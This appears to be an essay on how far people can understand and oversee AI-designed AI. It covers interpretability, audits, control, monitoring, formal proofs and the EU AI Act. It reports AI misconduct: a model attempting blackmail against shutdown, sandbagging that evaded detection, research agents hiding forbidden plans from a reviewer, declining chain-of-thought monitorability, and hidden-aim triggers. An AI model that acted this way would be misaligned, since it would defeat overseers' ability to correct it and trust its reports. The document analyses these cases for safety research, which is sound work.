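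The other weakness is that findings go out of date. A Common Criteria evaluation examines a particular version of a product, but AI companies change their systems constantly, and an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

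When the paper appeared in January 2026, the levels were only a proposal. Some existing assessments may deserve the label AAL-1, since Brundage and colleagues modelled that level on the best of them, but this is not the same as an audit under agreed rules. The paper calls for research and first trials for the two highest levels.

None of its eight design principles requires the AI model itself to be simple or well structured, whereas the Common Criteria requires this of products from EAL5 upward. Probably no company could meet such a requirement with today's neural networks. The Common Criteria also requires the manufacturer to provide an implementation so detailed that the product can be generated from it without further design decisions. A file with a network's weights, together with the program that runs them, would meet this definition. But the evaluator would also need a modular design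 describing what each part does, which doesn't exist for a trained network until someone has worked out how the network functions. This is one reason some proposed AI evaluations would directly test whether people understand how a model works.

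## What people can know about an AI system that AI designed

Testing whether people understand an AI system requires deciding what they should understand about it. This could be the trained network, the code and training method that produced its weights, or the research reasoning that led a person or another AI system to choose that method.

For the trained heat pump controller, the network is the file of numbers on the chip, the method includes the simulated rooms and the score, and the reasoning would include why the score penalises compressor wear instead of counting starts. An engineer could fully know the method and the reasoning and still not know what the network does when it is −10 °C outside.

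### How much AI designs

Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code and that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The 80 per cent figure doesn't show who designed the code.

AI also supplies some of the material that networks learn from. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025. One participant, from a leading AI company, was using internal AI tools to create about a thousand training environments. Companies also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. AI systems therefore influence the weights, but the training procedure still sets them.

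People do more of the research reasoning, though their share is shrinking. Toner and colleagues distinguish engineering tasks, such as fixing bugs, from scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting unexpected results. In 2025, AI was most useful for engineering. According to newer Anthropic figures relayed by gentic.news, the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. People are apparently still better at the broader task of choosing which problem is worth months of work.

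In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. The figure is a rough estimate because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

AI can increase researchers' output without speeding up research by the same factor. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. But in August the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is on a path where people keep control of the direction. Claude is therefore only a partial example of AI-designed AI.

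### What the system does

People can find out what an AI system does by testing it, whoever designed it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such tests of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A test like this establishes how often something happens under the tested conditions, and even then it can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 180 independent runs. Its true rate of misbehaviour could still be 1.7 per cent, because a model with that rate has about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 180 without a lapse:

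(1 − 0.017)¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05

More runs would lower this limit, but they wouldn't help if the system behaved differently in tests than in use. For example, the simulated rooms might produce smooth temperature readings, while a real sensor's readings jitter. The trained controller could then learn to protect the compressor only when the readings are smooth, and it would pass every further test in the simulator.

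Language models can notice signs in a text that they are being tested. Anthropic researchers examined the effect of this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an assistant with access to a company's emails, which reveal that an executive plans to shut the assistant down that day and that he is having an affair. In 30 runs of each of six versions of the scenario, the model never attempted blackmail, but in 71 per cent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

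The researchers then suppressed the internal signals for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model identified the test in only 3 per cent of these runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still usually declined on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. The suppressed words also included "experiment" and "benchmark", so the intervention may have changed more than its recognition of the test. But the original result of 0 in 180 was a poor guide to what the model would do if it took the situation to be real.

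Tests of ability have a similar weakness. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so undetected. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

### How it works

Gurnee and colleagues found the signals for "fake" and "fictional" with a method they call the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which the next layer modifies. After the last layer, it converts the numbers into a score for each token that could come next. The lens takes a list from a middle layer and estimates which words it makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on:

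1. For many lists from that layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number would affect the numbers in the last layer, at the same point in the text and at later points.
2. They average these effects over a thousand texts, which gives a table of numbers, J.
3. To read a particular list h, they multiply it by J and then apply W, the model's own conversion from last-layer numbers to word scores.

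Apart from some rescaling, the calculation is:

scores = W × J × h

Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to mention a concept from the use that one text happens to make of it.

One of their test sentences is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. To test whether "spider" influenced the answer, the researchers swapped its strength with that of "ant" and left everything else in the list unchanged. The model then answered "6".

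Woodward's conditions require an intervention on the animal to affect the answer only through the animal. The signal for "spider" might also have contained some information about "eight", so swapping it could have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers at different depths in the network. The animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, so the model apparently identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

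The swap produced the expected answer for 70 per cent of 50 such questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Most failures occurred when the lens had detected the original concept weakly.

The same swap can change one behaviour and leave another untouched:

| What the researchers swapped | What they asked for | What the model did |
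|---|---|---|
| Spanish for French, with a Spanish passage | A famous author in the passage's language | Named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Spanish for French, with the same passage | A continuation of the passage | Continued in fluent Spanish, as before |
| Numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, with text in lines of equal width | The number of characters in a line | Answered 65 instead of 46 |
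| Numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, with the same text | A continuation with the same line width | Broke the lines in the same place as before |

The model must represent the length of its lines somewhere to break them correctly, but evidently not in the signals that the lens detects. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing "automatic". When they suppressed the strongest signals across many layers, the model could hardly answer questions that needed two steps of reasoning, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative.

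The signals account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal numbers. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the lens explains, since a small signal can decide an answer, as "spider" did. A person who relies on the lens can say which concept led to certain answers, but very little about how the model writes grammatical Spanish. She also can't predict whether a new task will depend on these signals. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the signals.

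Even when the lens works, it gives only a list of words, without the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear in a correct calculation or a confused one. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. As with Thompson's evolved circuit, interventions have revealed some of the dependencies between parts, but not the whole mechanism.

### Why it was designed that way

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct unwanted behaviour in language models and record the reasons for their designs. Before each training run, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" that explained its motivation, the training objective and the data. It couldn't revise the paper afterwards, so it couldn't make up a reason that fitted the result. An AI monitor compared the paper with the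 code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

These rules make the mini-papers fairly reliable about what each method does, but less useful for finding out why the agent chose it, because the monitor can't compare a motive with the code. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One wrote in its private reasoning, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Someone who read only the mini-paper would have mistaken this defence for the agent's real reason.

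A record can mislead without deceit. Almost all the methods for reducing sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief) used the same basic approach, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its dominance in the published literature. Each mini-paper may give a sound technical argument for the approach, but the agent may have chosen it mainly because most of what it had read used it. This pattern becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of records. Human researchers also follow fashions, and their papers seldom mention it.

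A monitor detected the eight disguised plans because it also read the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. Monitorability, a weaker property, is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the text. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful in every step.

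In its system card for Astra, a technical account of the model, OpenAI describes a "substantial" decrease in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. On a measure of this control, it scored 60.9 per cent and its predecessor 16.1 per cent, according to the trade publication Forkast. These scores are relevant to faithfulness, though they do not measure it, because a model that can choose what its reasoning contains can leave out the real reason.

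OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The experiments with the Jacobian lens give this some support. Suppressing a model's internal signals harmed its mathematics much less when it could write out the steps, so the model seems to rely partly on the written text in hard tasks, though it can do easy ones without it. For example, one of Anthropic's models calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

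Changes to a model's architecture may leave less of its reasoning in text that people can read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, in which the same layers run several times before the model writes the next token. The safety experts Fortune cites feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of the reasoning steps. They did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. If a model whose reasoning people could not read designed another AI system, people would still have its code and the records of its experiments, but its comparison of alternatives might never have been written down.

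### How to change it

Chen and colleagues mainly studied whether AI can improve another model's behaviour. They chose ten alignment failures, meaning kinds of behaviour developers don't want, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and breaches of privacy. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small language model. Every agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and shared the result with the others. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

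Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard tests), scored from 0 to 1. The agents tried to increase the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 achieves half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which favors even progress. If two benchmarks have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3. If either share is zero, the combined score is zero.

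For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A method selected partly on that benchmark still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in simulated conversations it reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison. Results from improving a single benchmark did not carry over in this way.

The agents' best methods also beat the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers, who had worked on seven of the ten failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

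In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, it brought the model to an alignment score of 65 per cent on tests that people chose. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 per cent.

To limit side effects, the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the small model's scores in mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. A method could still pass if it caused a loss too small to be statistically significant, or a loss of some other ability. Fixing one failure can also worsen another, and the ability tests would not detect, for example, that a less sycophantic model had become more careless with private information. So in the experiment with Opus 4.8, the researchers had the agent work on all ten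 failures at once and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse.

The results show that the methods worked, but none of them measures whether a person understood why. A reader of the mini-papers could learn what an agent did and what it expected to happen. The researchers also varied the ingredients in one run and found that the training objective mattered more than the data. This finding provides some understanding in Woodward's sense, because a person can learn from it what would have made a difference. But they cannot learn from it what changed inside the network, or under which conditions the old behaviour might return. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

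People may not need that knowledge when a good benchmark exists and a failed attempt takes only half an hour. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research has no such benchmark. An AI system's argument that the next model is safe could look convincing but contain a serious error that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then be confident that they had succeeded when they had failed, like the programmer who deleted the five-minute rule and saw that the pump still ran.

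### Are people falling behind?

In *Science* in June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI advancement* summarises their warning that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that people understand AI less and less while AI gets better at modelling people. TechRadar says AI systems do this design work "independently", which goes further than Anthropic's figures, in which people still supervise the work and set its direction.

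The review bottleneck at Anthropic supports Horvitz and West's view, as does the judgement of Toner and colleagues that researchers already find it hard to fully understand what today's AI systems produce. Toner and colleagues expect more automation to leave people with fewer results they can read and less time to review them.

But AI tools also help people to understand systems. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic publication in which new data scientists give the coding tool Claude Code the company's entire codebase, and it explains which sources feed which displays. According to the publication, security engineers who use it to trace how a program runs during an incident solve problems three times as fast as before, when they took 10 to 15 minutes of reading. The company is praising its own product, and its figure measures speed, not understanding. An engineer may solve the problem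 sooner because she understands the program sooner, or because she no longer needs to understand it. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero are better evidence that people can acquire at least some knowledge from a machine.

People could understand more of an AI system than before and still understand a smaller share of it. Suppose an engineer can review all the code her team writes. If AI triples her reviewing speed but quadruples the team's output, she understands three times as much code as before, but a quarter of the new code goes unread. To find out whether this is happening, an AI company could ask its engineers the same questions about each new model, such as which part of the training made it less sycophantic. It could then check their answers by training a small model without that part.

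## Which understanding oversight of AI-designed AI needs

An engineer who has read only three-quarters of her team's new code may still understand enough to oversee the system, depending on what she has to decide. The table lists six decisions people may face about an AI system and the least they need to understand to make each one on good grounds.

| Decision | Least understanding needed |
|---|---|
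| Allow a bounded use | What the system does in that use, and how the limit that keeps it there works |
| Predict its behaviour in new conditions | Which features of a situation its behaviour depends on |
| Diagnose an incident | The causes of that incident, far enough back to name a change that would have prevented it |
| Modify the system | What else depends on the changed part, which assumptions the old design relied on, and how harm would first show |
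| Rule out hidden aims | How the system chooses its actions, completely enough to leave no room for another aim |
| Let it design a successor | Whatever the successor's intended use requires, on evidence that doesn't depend on the designer's word |

**Bounded use.** Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell the trained heat pump controller, though nobody can find the five-minute wait in its weights. The manufacturer could add a separate timer that holds the relay open for five minutes after every stop. It would need to know how the timer works, that the network can't affect it, and from tests that rooms stay warm, but it could leave the network unexplained. Tests alone would not be enough, because a householder might move the sensor to a place no one had tested.

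**New conditions.** To predict how the controller will perform at −10 °C, the manufacturer needs to know what the network responds to, but not what each weight contributes. If the network responds only to the room's temperature and the time since the last stop, the weather can affect it only through those two, so a test in a fast-cooling room can stand in for one in a hard winter.

An incident investigator needs to explain only one event. Knowing that the compressor restarted 400 times that day is not enough, because the sensor, the network or the relay could have been at fault. She can stop once she finds that the compressor would have run normally if the sensor had been somewhere else.

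**Modifying** a system takes more understanding, because a change can affect how it behaves in situations that have not arisen yet. Tests can replace some of that understanding if faults appear quickly and people can undo the harm.

**Hidden aims.** A hidden aim is a goal that a system pursues but conceals from its testers. To rule one out, people have to know that nothing in the system would lead it to act on such a goal in any situation. A tool like the Jacobian lens detects only a small part of a model's internal signals, so it might reveal a hidden aim but can't rule one out. Nobody can yet explain a large language model completely enough to rule out hidden aims, so for now people can only make them less likely.

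People who can check an AI system independently don't have to understand the AI that designed it, just as a buyer doesn't have to understand the engineer. But if their only evidence is the designer's own reports and tests, an error or hidden aim in the designer can pass unnoticed into its successor. Limits on the designer don't help either, because they don't restrict the successor.

### The argument from untested situations

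Some of these entries assume that observing a system's behaviour is not enough. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Tests examine only a sample of the situations a system may meet.
2. The system may behave differently outside that sample.
3. A prediction about an untested situation is warranted only if people know the mechanism or if something independent limits what the system can do.

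It follows that without a known mechanism or an independent limit, people have no good grounds for relying on the system in untested situations.

The first premise fails only for very simple systems. A tester can try all 10,000 codes of a four-digit lock, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs.

The second premise is true of everything, so it matters only if there is a particular reason to expect a difference. There are such reasons for AI. Thompson's circuit failed above the temperatures at which it had evolved, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers had suppressed the signals it used to detect tests.

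In the worst case, no amount of testing would reveal a model's hidden aim. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) alludes to a thought experiment about RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A model with a hidden aim could behave well until it reads a text containing those primes, which would be evidence that technology had advanced and the tests were probably over. The model could recognise the primes by multiplying them, just as anyone can check that 53 × 61 = 3,233, but the testers can't produce them. The thought experiment shows that such a model is possible, but doesn't show that one is likely.

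The third premise is too strong, because a long and varied record can support a prediction even when the mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they had good grounds for expecting it to work on the next patient. They had seen it work on very many people, the next patient's body was much like the others, and aspirin doesn't behave differently during a trial. AI-designed AI often lacks such a record, because each generation may differ from the last in ways nobody has tried before.

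Knowing a mechanism doesn't entirely remove the problem either, because researchers confirm an explanation of a network by experimenting on a sample of inputs, and the explanation may fail on others. An independent limit, such as a timer, also has to work in situations nobody has tested, but a timer is much easier to understand than a network.

Even with a weaker third premise, the argument still shows that tests alone are poor grounds for trusting a new kind of system in unfamiliar conditions, especially if the system might recognise that it is being tested. People disagree about what to add to the tests.

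### Tests with external limits

One answer is to limit what the system can do without trying to explain how it works. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris defended a version of this, which they call control, in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024). They argue that developers should assume a model may be working against them, and use monitoring and restrictions that would prevent a catastrophe even if it is. Developers test these measures by having a model try its best to defeat them.

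This has the advantage that developers mainly need to know what a model can do, rather than what it wants. Hubinger himself thinks behavioural tests are probably adequate for that (*When can we trust model evaluations?*, 2023). If developers train a model on a task, the training penalises it for pretending to be incapable. But a model that only pretends to share their aims can score as well as one that does share them, so training doesn't correct the pretence. The argument covers only abilities that developers have trained the model to show. A model can underperform undetected in ordinary tests, as OpenAI found with Astra.

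In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also emphasises how much people could learn from a model's behaviour, especially if AIs do much of the experimental work. But he treats tools that reveal the model's internal reasoning as a second resource, so he doesn't hold that tests and limits are enough.

Limits work well for a heat pump because a relay has only two positions. They work less well for an AI that designs its successor, because the design can do harm only after people accept it and take it outside the limits. Defenders can reasonably answer that the successor will have its own limits, as long as people can still build limits it can't defeat. Greenblatt and Shlegeris don't expect that to last for systems far more capable than people.

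### Evaluations that require understanding

Hubinger proposes that developers also be required to show that they understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it". The requirement would become stricter as models become more capable. Developers could choose how to meet it, for example by appealing to the training process instead of the network's internal workings. In his view, checking a finished model for deception may be harder than preventing deception during training, because the checker would be working against a capable, deceptive model.

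He admits that nobody knows how to prove such understanding. He and the people who commented on his post discussed several possible tests, none of which is sufficient:

| Possible test of understanding | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Scramble the parts of the network that an explanation calls irrelevant, and see whether the behaviour survives (causal scrubbing) | An explanation that calls every part relevant passes automatically |
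| Find differences between models that someone has altered on purpose (an auditing game) | It tests the tools more than anyone's understanding of one particular model |
| Predict how the model will behave on new tasks | The developer could train a similar model and watch it, without understanding either |
| Correct a fault only by removing training data | Retraining a leading model without the data costs too much |
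| Explain every failure after it has happened | This comes too late if a failure is irreversible |

The fourth test seems the most promising, because a developer can pass it only if she knows which data caused the fault. She could try it on small models, though the result might not hold for large ones.

The idea has influenced research more than rules. In 2025, Anthropic researchers including Hubinger trained a model to have a hidden aim and ran an auditing game in which four teams tried to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. This supports Hubinger's view that behaviour alone is a weak basis for judging aims, although there were only four teams and the researchers had planted the aim.

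Hubinger's talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* describes a company policy under which internal teams comment on reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Their review of the evidence doesn't test whether anyone understands the model. No regulator or company appears to require proof that someone understands a model before it is released, and the proposed AI Assurance Levels don't include such a requirement.

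### Enough interpretability for the task

On a less demanding view, people need to understand only the part of a model that bears on the decision at hand. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved towards this view in 2025, when it stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and turned to specific safety problems. In the experiment with the blackmail scenario, for example, researchers wanted to know whether Claude behaved well partly because it had recognised the test, and they could find out without explaining the rest of the network.

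This is often enough to diagnose an incident or predict behaviour in a named condition. A critic can object that people have to know which question to ask, and that a hidden aim may depend on signals their tool doesn't detect.

Defenders can reply that several imperfect checks are better than one. If each of three checks misses a fifth of hidden aims, and they miss them independently, together they miss only 0.8 per cent:

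0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

However, the checks are unlikely to be independent. A model that recognises tests might defeat all three for the same reason, which could bring the combined figure close to 20 per cent. Partial interpretability therefore works well for most rows of the first table, but not for the one about hidden aims.

### Delegating the understanding

Another AI system might be able to understand a system that people can't. OpenAI's 2023 plan for aligning very capable AI relied on building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Google DeepMind's safety agenda proposes that cheap monitors watch AI systems and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) describes both proposals and objects that a reliable automated overseer is itself one of the goals of alignment research.

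The circle is not hopeless. People could start with an overseer weak enough for them to test thoroughly, and use it to check a slightly stronger one. But each step can pass on the errors of the last, so people still need to be able to check several things themselves:

- They put the right question to the overseer. "Does the new controller pass every test?" would not reveal that the tests never move the sensor.
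- The overseer can answer that kind of question. They can find out by giving it systems with flaws they have planted, although this covers only flaws they can think of.
- It doesn't share the system's blind spots, as it might if both came from the same training.
- Someone acts when it raises an alarm.

Oversight also needs a way to settle disagreements between AI systems. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check a striking result by a newer OpenAI model. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы* (2026), Sol called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That doesn't prove the result wrong, and someone who couldn't follow the mathematics couldn't tell which system was right.

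### Proofs that people can trust without following them

A computer can check the proofs of some of these mathematical results, which is better than asking another language model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of new results by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the collection contained 722 manuscripts and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

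Lean's checking program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. Checking requires no insight, and a proof of a million steps takes longer to check than one of ten but is no harder. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so a reader should check that no "sorry" remains. Quartz (2026) found none in the ten proofs that OpenAI released in August.

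A person who relies on such a proof still has to read what it proves. For example, a manuscript might claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, an unsolved problem, while its Lean file mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The computer will accept a one-line proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof is correct but doesn't support the manuscript's claim.

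OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs. A computer checking a Lean proof would have rejected the faulty step.

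Correct proofs can still be unintelligible. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting, and understood so little that he would have rejected it as a referee. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, of which only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

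This is a serious loss for mathematicians, because they often learn more from the idea behind a proof than from the result. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called for a return to science centred on human understanding. An engineer who only wants to use a theorem loses much less. If the theorem is stated correctly and the computer has accepted the proof, she has excellent reason to rely on it, even if nobody knows why it is true.

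### Why safety is harder to state than a theorem

An overseer would like the same assurance about an AI system, and can have it for some properties. An engineer could prove that the original heat pump program never closes the relay within five minutes of opening it, because this is a precise claim about the program and its clock. Whether the controller is safe also depends on the compressor, the sensor's position and the householder. A proof of safety would need a mathematical description of all of these, and would apply to the real heat pump only as far as that description was accurate.

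A language model's safety is even harder to specify, because no one can define harm precisely. The same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner. Developers can train another model to score answers for harmfulness, but proving that the scores stay low wouldn't prove that the answers are harmless. Designers who use AI to search for a system with low scores might get one that exploits the scorer's mistakes, much as Thompson's program exploited physical effects that the chip's makers had not intended.

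A theorem also stays true, whereas an AI system can become unsafe when someone connects it to a new tool. Proofs are therefore most useful for the external limits, such as showing that a program can't send data over the network, and much less useful for the model's aims.

### More research than people can read

Checking every result individually may be impossible. Lermen imagines 10,000 AI researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly 860 billion tokens a day. A thousand people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day. If a word counts as one token, they can read about one ten-thousandth of the output.

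World AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If the number of agents grew at the same rate, people could read only about a millionth of their output after four years. Lermen concludes that people will have to rely on summaries that leave out more and more.

These numbers are on the high side. The speed of 1,000 tokens a second comes from a demonstration with one model, and 10,000 agents running at once might be much slower. But the conclusion would hold even at a hundredth of that speed, because people could still read only 1 per cent of the output.

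It is less clear how much of this is new. A laboratory director doesn't follow all of her human researchers' thinking either. She can rely on their reports because other people who understand the work would notice many of the mistakes in them. If AI systems do the research and write the summaries, that safeguard disappears unless people check some of the work themselves.

Reading a random sample would help with common errors but not with rare ones. Suppose people read 300 of 10,000 reports. If 1 per cent of the reports contain a serious error, the chance of finding at least one is about 95 per cent:

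1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only one report contains a serious error, the chance of finding it is 3 per cent. People would therefore do better to decide beforehand which reports could do the most damage, such as those that change how a successor is trained, and read all of those.

### A minimum for the overseer

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled as an argument for a "minimum viable level of human understanding", try to say how much an overseer must know. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold and define it by three abilities:

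- **Verification:** she can find unsupported steps and contradictions in an AI system's output, even when it reads smoothly.
- **Reconstruction:** she can rebuild the reasoning behind the output, including its assumptions and trade-offs, without AI and under time pressure.
- **Boundary awareness:** she can tell when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop or call for help.

The threshold depends on the role. A doctor doesn't need to be able to make every diagnosis alone, but she should be able to list plausible alternatives and notice when the findings contradict a recommendation. Lin and colleagues want institutions to test these abilities without AI assistance, for example by planting errors in patients' records. The proposal's main strength is that it defines understanding by what a person can do rather than by how well she thinks she understands.

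Their claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold has less support. They argue that the collapse is sudden because routine work conceals the loss until something unusual happens. The concealment is plausible and resembles Bainbridge's argument about automation. But a loss that people discover suddenly may have happened gradually, and the paper has no experiment that could distinguish the two. It also gives no method for locating the threshold.

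Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another. The householder is a counterexample. He can't reconstruct anything about his heat pump, but he can switch it off and call an installer, which is all his role requires. Reconstruction is also the hardest ability to demand of people overseeing AI-designed AI. If a system designs a training method that its overseers could not have invented, they may learn to explain it afterwards, but they are unlikely to do so under time pressure. Lin and colleagues say that the threshold doesn't require "full reasoning reconstruction", but they don't specify how much reconstruction is enough.

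Their advice for cases in which nobody can reach the minimum is more useful. The organisation should redesign the system, narrow the overseer's role or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. It should not blame an overseer for missing what she had no means of understanding. For AI-designed AI, narrowing the role might mean that people approve only bounded uses and postpone the decision about a successor.

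### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes some understanding a legal requirement. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select applicants. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
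- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

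Most of Article 14's requirements concern the first of the four questions, what the system does, including when it fails. Overseers don't have to know how a network produces its output or why its designers chose a certain training method. This level of understanding suits a bounded use, but it would not be enough to rule out hidden aims. The article also doesn't specify how to test whether an overseer understands the system's limitations.

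Designing other AI systems is not on the list of high-risk uses. If an AI system designs software for selecting applicants, Article 14 covers the software but generally not the AI system that designed it.

### One person or an organisation?

Article 14 mostly leaves open how overseers divide the work. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects against one person's carelessness, but both people need the same understanding.

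Most of the decisions in the first table require several kinds of expertise, and Lin and colleagues suggest treating the necessary understanding as a property of teams, records and routines as well as individuals. This is unavoidable for a large AI system because no one could learn everything about it in time. One group may know the training data, and another the tools for examining the network.

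But an organisation can have all the knowledge it needs and still make the wrong decision. In the heat pump company, one engineer knew what the compressor needed and the programmer knew what the code did. Nothing required them to talk before she deleted the rule. Dividing the understanding works only if someone knows who has which part and the people involved combine what they know before the decision.

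How far people can divide this understanding among themselves also depends on the time available. A company can take weeks to decide whether to let an AI system design its successor, and consult everyone who knows something relevant. The person on duty when an agent misbehaves may have minutes, so she has to know by herself which signs are dangerous and how to stop the agent, though others can find out later why it misbehaved. For slower decisions, a fixed procedure may be enough. The heat pump company could have saved its compressors with a rule that the engineer who chose them must approve any change to the timer.
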